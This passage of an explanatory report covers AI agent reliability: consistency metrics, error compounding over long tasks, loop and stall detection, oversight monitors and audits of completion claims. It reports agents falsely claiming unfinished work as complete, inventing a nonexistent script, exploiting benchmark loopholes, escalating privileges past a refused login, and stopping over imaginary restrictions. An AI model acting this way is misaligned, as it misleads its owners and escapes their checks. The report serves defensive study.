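The 17% applies to a task on which the agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt. A benchmark average of 80% could also mean that the agent always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and never on the rest. Its pass^8 for the whole benchmark would then be 80%, and a user could learn which jobs to delegate. You can't tell from the average alone which of these patterns an agent follows, or whether it falls somewhere in between.

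Agents usually fall somewhere between passing the same tasks every time and being equally likely to pass any task. Tian reports that GPT-5.2 passed 25.52% of the banking tasks in a newer version of τ-bench when it attempted each once, but 13.40% when it had to succeed four times out of four. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 0.4% of them on all four attempts (0.2552⁴). The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks, but its pass rate fell by nearly half when it had to repeat its successes.

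### Princeton's measurements of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this inconsistency and several other aspects of reliability. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of the 26 checked airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files.

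The formula for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the following ranges across the 15 agents, where 1 is the best possible score:

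| Measure | What it tests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result when the agent repeats a task | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools sometimes fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the request | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
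| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability (the quality of the agent's confidence estimates). Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

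Calibration and compliance improved the most. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completed from the ones it failed, did not improve on GAIA. It matters more than the other two to someone deciding which results to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in 80% of tasks but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying the tasks it had failed.

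Some good scores can be misleading. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency because it failed so regularly. Fault robustness only compares accuracy with and without faults, so high scores are compatible with the study in which agents often responded to ordinary errors with unsafe behaviour. An agent that got past a refused login by raising its own privileges would keep its full score if it then completed the task.

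None of these measures counts repeated steps, early stops or false completion reports. An agent that gave up at the same point in every run would look consistent. The study does show that one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good, which matters for all three failures.

### The argument from length

Another explanation for the gap between tests and real work is that real jobs are longer, so small error rates compound, as in the earlier calculation for the 80 files. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its success rate on a benchmark of short tasks would therefore be much higher than on long jobs.

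Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this argument on nine models in 10,664 runs. In the task closest to ordinary agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links. It learned where each link led only by calling a tool, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. The table shows how often five of the models reached the end of the chain.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
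|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Seven of the nine models completed every two-step chain, but none completed more than a third of the 16-step chains. A benchmark that stopped at four steps would have given three of these five models a perfect score.

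The collapse appears in this data, but pⁿ doesn't describe it well. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-step chains, so the formula predicts about 76% at 16 steps (0.87²), but it completed only 13%. Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 steps than on 4, which is impossible under the formula. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

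In the other, simpler tasks, the success rate per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Shortening the history the agent could see made performance fall faster as runs got longer, which fits the concern that compaction can remove information an agent still needs.

The paper's estimates for real benchmarks are less useful. It reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% figure may come from averaging separate curves for each model and task, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. The models are also old and mostly small by autumn 2026 standards.

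### Why measured horizons are so much longer

Measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, seem to contradict such an early collapse. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

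*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at about 110 minutes for o3. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The 16 hours refer to the time a human expert needs, while the 16 steps are consecutive tool calls. Still, a task that takes an expert two working days probably requires far more than 16 tool calls, and an agent that fails on most 16-step jobs could hardly complete half of such tasks.

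Newer models are better at individual steps, but recovering from errors probably matters too. The formula pⁿ gives the chance of success only if every mistake is final. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). In a 2025 paper, METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

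A benchmark's choice of tasks affects how much agents can recover from mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A programmer's agent can run tests, see what broke and try again, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customer may notice its mistake immediately and still be unable to undo it. For jobs with many such actions, pⁿ may remain a fair approximation of the chance of completing all n steps, where p is the chance of getting each one right, however good the agent is at debugging.

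An agent still fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so a user can't leave it alone with them. The horizon also doesn't show whether the agent stopped early, got stuck or reported unfinished work as complete. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found that agents that do well on parts of a task don't reliably succeed at the whole task.

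The length of real jobs explains part of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance, but how much it explains depends on how often the agent can detect and undo its mistakes, which a single success rate per step doesn't measure.

### Do these failures appear only in deployment?

These failures were reported from real accounts, but they also occur outside deployment. Researchers have since reproduced agents sleeping through work in ReLiveGym and stopping because of imaginary restrictions in OptionWorld. In the study of ordinary errors, agents used unauthorised workarounds in a container, with no real user present.

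Advani found false completion reports in existing runs of τ²-bench and AppWorld. Both benchmarks had recorded those runs as failures, but neither had a separate score for failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The repeated clicks that Shahnovsky and Dror counted also occurred in an existing benchmark, WebArena.

Ordinary tests rarely elicit these failures, and when they do, they rarely score them. Tests miss repeated clicks and false reports mostly because they don't score them, so researchers can find these failures by rereading traces they already have. Other failures need longer tests. A test of an agent that sleeps for three weeks has to cover those three weeks, at least in simulated time, and a test of whether an agent loses an instruction through compaction needs a job long enough to fill the context window.

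Simulations still lack some of what made the cases in real accounts harmful. Designers can only include obstacles they think of, and few would have planned for an agent that confuses a temporary folder with the user's home directory. Even deliberate variation tends to be tidy. Rabanser and colleagues added typing errors and abbreviations to their tasks but required every reworded request to keep all the original information, whereas people often leave out important details.

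Saved records from real work don't fully solve this problem, because conditions have changed since they were saved. Tian gives the example of a customer asking how many flights they took in the last seven days. The correct answer depends on the day of the question, so a fair replay needs a copy of the database and tools as they were then. Replaying work in an inbox would also require the people at the other end, who might have replied differently if the agent had sent a different message.

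Agents may also find signs that they are in a test. While checking their GAIA setup, the Princeton researchers found that the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. Many agents went straight to websites that held the answers, and one file they could access also contained the answers. These loopholes let agents answer correctly without doing the work, which a grader that checks only answers would count as success. The researchers closed the loopholes before publishing their final results.

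### How short deployed runs are

Records from deployment can also understate these failures, because many organisations don't let agents work alone for long. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) analysed survey responses from people who build agents, covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about run length, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5.

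Teams chose these limits partly because they couldn't predict how an agent would plan a longer job. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, developers had also laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, which leaves an agent little opportunity to drift. Some agents could only read data, such as one that wrote bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Others needed approval at critical steps or had their changes tested in a sandbox first.

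These precautions change which failures people can observe. An agent that hands over to a person after 10 steps can't repeat itself for hours, and one that can't write to a database can't enter an invoice twice. If an agent stops early, the person about to check its work may treat the stop as part of the normal handover.

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes n steps without an error with a probability of roughly pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step run fails about 10% of the time, while a 100-step run without recovery fails about 63% of the time. If a person checks and corrects the longer run after every 10 steps, they will need to fix about one segment on average, and the job may still succeed. A company could then record a success even though the agent would probably have failed alone.

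Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and relied instead on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. Their impression of how well an agent works therefore comes largely from short, supervised runs, which are poor evidence of how it will work without supervision.

The survey has its own selection problem, since agents too unreliable to deploy wouldn't be among the 86 systems. Many respondents also came from the researchers' professional networks. The data are from April to November 2025, and limits may have loosened since then as models improved. If an organisation raises its limit from 10 steps to 100, its earlier failure rate no longer applies, even with the same model and the same kind of work.

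## Detecting the failures during and after a run

A person who reviews a run every ten steps can catch a loop or an early stop, but reviewing takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. The harness can do part of this work. It carries out every tool call, so it can keep its own log of calls and results, which stays complete when compaction shortens the prompt. It can then detect a repeated step even if the model no longer has a record of the earlier one.

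### Two rules for repetition

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies two simple rules of this kind to tests that government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. In the cybersecurity part, two open models, identified only as E and F, attempted 119 puzzles ten times each. Each puzzle required the agent to find a hidden piece of text by solving a security problem, such as breaking a weak code.

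The same-call rule flags a run if the agent calls the same tool with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row. It flagged 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's. The reasoning rule compares the reasoning the agent writes before consecutive actions, and flags a run if two of these texts have a Jaccard similarity above 0.75. It flagged 55.3% of E's runs but only 3.6% of F's.

Jaccard similarity is the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

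J = shared words / all distinct words

Suppose an agent writes "I will open the sales report and check totals", and then "I must open the sales report, check totals". The first sentence has 9 distinct words, the second has 8, and they share 7. That makes 9 + 8 − 7 = 10 distinct words in total, so their similarity is 7/10, or 0.70. The rule doesn't detect the repetition, even though the agent's plan hasn't changed.

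The rule can also flag an agent that is making progress. Suppose an agent writes "I will repair file 12 and run the check" and then writes the same sentence about file 13. It has moved on to the next file, but the two sentences share 8 of the 10 distinct words they contain between them, which gives a score of 0.80.

The same-call rule has a similar weakness. In the report's example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a program three times. If the program was a game with a map, each command may have taken the agent somewhere new. The published rates therefore measure how often a pattern occurred, and the number of runs that were stuck could be lower or higher.

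The two models failed in clearly different ways. Model E gave up in fewer than 10% of its failed runs. On the harder of the two benchmarks, it used up its whole token budget in about 81% of its failed runs. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and Seah and colleagues write that repetition often appeared to make it give up.

Repetition can't account for all the cases where Model F gave up. The model failed about 60% of its runs and gave up in about 40% of those, or roughly 24% of all runs. If the 12.4% figure for repetition covers the same runs, repetition came before at most about half of the cases, and a monitor that looked only for repeated calls would have missed the rest.

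### Whether anything has changed

A better sign of a loop is that the agent's actions no longer change anything. A simple state-change test raises an alert when three steps in a row leave the environment state unchanged and return the same result. The invented trace below shows how this test compares with the two rules. The agent repeats its reasoning word for word within steps 1–3 and within steps 4–6, but gives a new reason for each search in steps 7–9.

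| Steps | Calls | Results | Same-call rule | Reasoning rule | State-change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Reads file 12 three times | The same text each time | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 4–6 | Asks three times whether a test run has finished | Queued, half done, finished | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| 7–9 | Searches for "style guide", "style-guide" and "guide to style" | Nothing found each time | No alert | No alert | Alert |

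Steps 1–3 are a real loop. In steps 4–6 the agent is polling, or checking repeatedly until something is ready, which is the right thing to do. Steps 7–9 are a loop with slightly varied arguments. Only the state-change test classifies all three correctly.

A check for repeated steps needs to look at both the environment and the results. An agent that edits three files may get the reply "saved" each time, even though the files have changed. An agent that reads three files changes nothing but gets different text from each. Even then, the check would raise a false alert if an agent sensibly looked for a lost file in three folders and found nothing, or if it asked about a test run three times while the run was still queued. The check would also miss a loop in which every result included the current time, because no two results would be identical.

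*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. This doesn't count polling that shows progress, but it would also miss the varied searches. By this measure, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks on the CodeGym benchmark when its full history was in the prompt, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps.

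Runs with loops also failed more often. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its runs with loops and 68% of those without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%. For the agents that investigated IT faults, however, repeated steps barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones. The stricter definition may explain part of the difference. Hard tasks could also cause both loops and failures, so a loop may be a warning sign without causing the failure.

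OpenHands, an open-source harness, detects a loop when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This rule misses an agent that alternates between two pages, so some harnesses also compare earlier steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that computes a short code from the name and arguments of each tool call and keeps the last 20 codes. It catches loops within three repetitions.

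Looking further back for repeated calls can produce more false alarms. An agent repairing 80 files may run the same test command after each repair. With three calls per file, that command appears six or seven times in 20 calls, and every use is worthwhile. To tell this from a loop, the harness has to check whether a file changed between the tests.

*AgentLoop* (2026) handles varied arguments by checking whether neighbouring sets of calls and results are similar, rather than identical. But the developer then has to choose a similarity threshold, and the paper describes its default thresholds as fixed settings without a theoretical basis.

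A deeper problem with a state-change test is that an agent can change things without making progress. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent that helped run vending machines. While waiting for staff to handle refunds, the agent wrote at length about an "apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Each note changed the environment state, as did each check by Ash, the agent that wrote the time into a file and then monitored the file. A harness can identify such activity as useless only if it has been given the job's requirements.

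### Items, deadlines and budgets

Detecting early stops requires the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues found in OpenHands' code that it treats a reply without a tool call as a finished job, as Anthropic's harness does. Its detector for stuck agents is separate and never flags an agent that stops after file 11 with a polite closing message.

A list of required items, kept where the model can't edit it, would catch partial completion. In a run covering 80 files, the harness stores all 80 names at the start and marks a file as done only when a check of that file passes. If the agent tries to finish with 69 files not yet done, the harness can make it continue or tell the owner which files remain. Vanik's stop hook searched the agent's last message for suspicious phrases, but a list works regardless of what the agent writes.

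The list should also let the agent mark a file as blocked and give a reason. Otherwise, the harness would keep sending the agent back to a file it has no password for. The experiment with goal mode showed that an agent under such pressure may bypass a restriction it had rightly respected.

A list can also show when an agent should stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them. In those runs, it mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report in only four runs. A harness that checked whether the goal had been reached could have ended InternVL's 201 unreported runs as soon as the work was done.

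Somebody has to write the list and the checks, which isn't possible for open-ended goals. Poor work will also pass a weak check. And a list doesn't reveal duplicates, since an email the agent sent twice still counts as sent.

A stalled agent may make no calls, which leaves a repetition rule with nothing to compare, but a deadline can still catch the stall. The agent in ReLiveGym that slept for three weeks would have triggered an alert on the first day without a digest. For a polling job, the deadline is the time by which the test run should have finished, and repeated status checks are fine until then. Deadlines take almost no effort to check, but one that is too tight will flag slow, careful work. A missed deadline also doesn't show whether the agent is asleep, stuck or waiting for a person.

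Budgets limit the damage from undetected loops. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, common harness software already offers limits on turns, time, retries and spending. A single limit for the whole job can let one file use up most of the calls. Suppose the 80-file job has a limit of 300 calls. The agent uses 34 calls to list the files and repair the first 11, then gets stuck on file 12, where it can waste the remaining 266. If each file has a limit of 15 calls, the harness can mark file 12 as blocked after 15 and move the agent to file 13.

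A token limit may prevent few runs from succeeding. In the joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and the benefit of more tokens had begun to level off before 1 million. Many of Model E's failed runs could therefore have ended much earlier without changing the result. These findings come from two models and one kind of puzzle, and Seah and colleagues warn that too low a limit could hide what more capable models can do.

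When a limit ends a run, the agent also can't report what it thinks it has achieved. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, nearly all the attempts without a final claim of success or failure had hit a budget limit. Counts of false completion reports should leave such runs out, because ending without a report isn't the same as honestly admitting failure. The harness can report the unfinished items itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explaining what was finished and what went wrong, and saving the state so that someone can resume the job.

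### Monitors that read the run

Fixed rules don't catch every failure, so developers also have language models read what the agents write. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers. Its staff could follow most customer conversations, but they couldn't also read every tool call and all the agents' reasoning.

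Andon Labs therefore ran "oversight agents" alongside the others to look for clear misbehaviour and report it immediately. To save money, the company gave each one only a small window of recent messages. The windows overlapped so that related messages at the edge of one window would appear together in the next. The company also occasionally gave a reasoning model much larger pieces of the history to look for problems that develop slowly.

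The company says the main weakness of the small windows is lack of context, because without it a monitor often can't tell whether an agent's statement is true. In one conversation, a GPT-5 agent claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When an employee questioned it, the agent gave the script's name and a list of inputs, but no such script existed. The account might have looked detailed and consistent to a monitor that read only the messages, but a program comparing it with the agent's list of tools would have found nothing under that name.

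A monitor can miss an early stop for the same reason. If the window begins at file 9, it may not show that the job had 80 files. Andon Labs' experience shows how such a system works, but the company doesn't report how many failures its monitors caught or missed, so we can't judge how well they performed.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs (2%) get stuck. A monitor that catches 90% of the stuck runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 980 healthy ones will produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are correct.

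With a worse agent that got stuck in 28.9% of runs, the same monitor would raise about 260 true alerts and 36 false ones, so 88% of its alerts would be correct. A monitor that performs well in tests designed to make agents fail may therefore give a larger share of false alerts in ordinary use, even if it is just as accurate.

These figures assume one verdict per run. If a monitor instead read each run in 20 separate windows, and each healthy window had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of healthy runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) would raise at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but a false-alarm rate that sounds low per window can still be far too high per run.

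A second check for state changes can help filter out false alarms. If it dismissed 80% of the 49 false alarms and kept all 18 true alerts, about 65% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

How many false alarms people can tolerate also depends on what an alert triggers. Cancelling every flagged run would end 49 healthy jobs to stop 18 stuck ones. A reminder to the agent does less harm when the alarm is false. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a genetic data analysis system whose model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. The harness detected this 14 times in six sessions and each time told the model to summarise its work. The loop ended in 12 of those cases. In the other two, it continued until the call limit, and a separate program then checked the files on disk.

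Blocking the repeated call seems to help less. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of running the call again. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate barely changed. The blocker prevented the repeated action, which would matter a great deal for a payment, but it didn't help the agent choose a better action.

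Training worked better. The researchers collected cases from the model's own runs in which it repeated a call and later did something else, and trained it to prefer the later action. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average task took 4.7 steps instead of 15. But the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the loops had apparently wasted steps on tasks the model couldn't solve anyway. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

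### Checking finished work

After a run, the most reliable way to test a completion report is to compare it with the environment state. In seconds, a program can check all 80 files and count how many the agent opened, according to the harness's log, and how many it changed. In the case Russell described, this count would have shown that the agent opened 11 files but reported 80.

The owner needs both the log and the folder. A file without faults looks the same whether the agent reviewed it or skipped it, so the owner needs the log to tell which happened. The owner can't tell from the log whether a repair was any good, and has to check the repaired file in the folder.

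The check must also cover the place where the work was supposed to go. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the main project, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. A check only that the new branch existed would have passed. Claims like this one, made while requirements remained unfinished, were the largest group in the study, accounting for 110 of the 339 false or unsupported claims.

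For actions with outside effects, the checker should count the effects exactly, so that a duplicate invoice doesn't pass.

Many requirements, such as that a summary be fair, are too loose for a program to test. A model that didn't do the work can judge these, but it needs the original instruction and access to the files. If it only reads the first agent's account, it adds little evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An owner could then receive the same false claim from two agents and take the second as confirmation.

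Advani tested whether five models could separate false claims of success from true ones in customer-service runs, using only the record of each run. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the judge rated every false claim as more suspicious than every true one. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had succeeded, but false reports contain such messages too.

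A much simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise words that tend to accompany false claims, scored 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims, but half of those runs would be false alarms.

Advani compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the judge was tested on a mix of runs that limited its score. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false claims, compared with nearly half in the judge's. When nearly half of all runs are false claims, reviewing 10% of the runs can find only about a fifth of the false claims, even if a perfect judge chooses which runs to review. The AUROC scores don't depend on this mix, and they show that the program did do better, though by less than the gap between 72% and 13% suggests.

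The program's score fell to about 0.67–0.69 when it moved between airline and shop conversations without retraining, and recovering much of the loss took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. Advani recommends using the program to decide which runs people review first, and checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

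Newer models still sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench*, Astra reported success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts in one harness and 26.8% in another.

### How many files to open

When a person has to judge quality, checking all 80 files may take too long, so the owner might open three at random. How well this works depends on how many the agent skipped. If it skipped 69 of the 80, the chance that all three files come from the 11 it handled is

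(11/80) × (10/79) × (9/78) ≈ 0.002

The audit therefore has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one skipped file. Three files are enough to detect a report that is as false as the one Russell described.

A small omission is much harder to find. If the agent skipped one file out of 15, checking three at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. For an 80% chance, the owner would have to open 12 files, and opening all 15 would take little more work.

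Passing the audit is also weak evidence that the agent skipped no files. If it had skipped 49 of the 80 files, three random files would all look fine about 5% of the time. So three good files make it unlikely that the agent skipped most of the job, but it could still easily have skipped 8 files. The audit would find at least one of those 8 only 27% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require checking 24 files.

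These calculations assume that the owner opens files at random and recognises a skipped file on opening it. If the agent chooses the examples, it may present the ones it finished. The owner should pick them after the run from the original list, because the agent's report might leave out some files.

Counting and sampling work well together. A program can quickly confirm that the agent opened and checked all 80 files, and the owner can then use the available time to judge whether a few of the repairs are good.

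### When a check afterwards is too late

An audit can reveal that an agent paid the wrong supplier, but only after the money has gone. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in September 2025, considers when software should monitor an agent as it works and either stop it or call a person. Its authors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

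According to the report, how much failure detection an agent needs depends on three factors. The first is how much harm a failure could do, which is high for agents that handle health matters or sensitive data and low for those that arrange meetings. The second is whether anyone can undo the action, and the report classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do, because failures are harder to follow in an agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions than in one with a fixed sequence of steps.

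By these criteria, an agent repairing copies of 80 files hardly needs real-time detection, since the owner can check the folder afterwards and start again. If the same agent may email the people who wrote those files, the harness should check each message before it goes out. An agent that pays invoices needs a check before every payment, because idempotency keys would stop an exact retry from paying twice but would not stop a first payment to the wrong account.

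Because no single control catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. Andon Labs had a person review some actions in advance. The reviewer blocked an email that one of its vending-machine agents had drafted to MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms, which was far outside the agent's business. In another case, customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A person had to approve the final purchase, so the order was never placed. Anyone approving it would notice the price, even if the conversation didn't reveal the impersonation.

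Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly adjusted system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. An alert helps only if someone can act on it, which Summer Yue couldn't do from her phone.

Leaving detection to users would be cheaper, but it is likely to work worst for the most harmful failures, since participants in the study by Mittal and colleagues rated severe failures as harder to notice. Automated detection depends on records, and a later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records organisations need for monitoring. If a harness saves only the closing message, nobody can check the run for repeated calls or count how many of the 80 files the agent opened.
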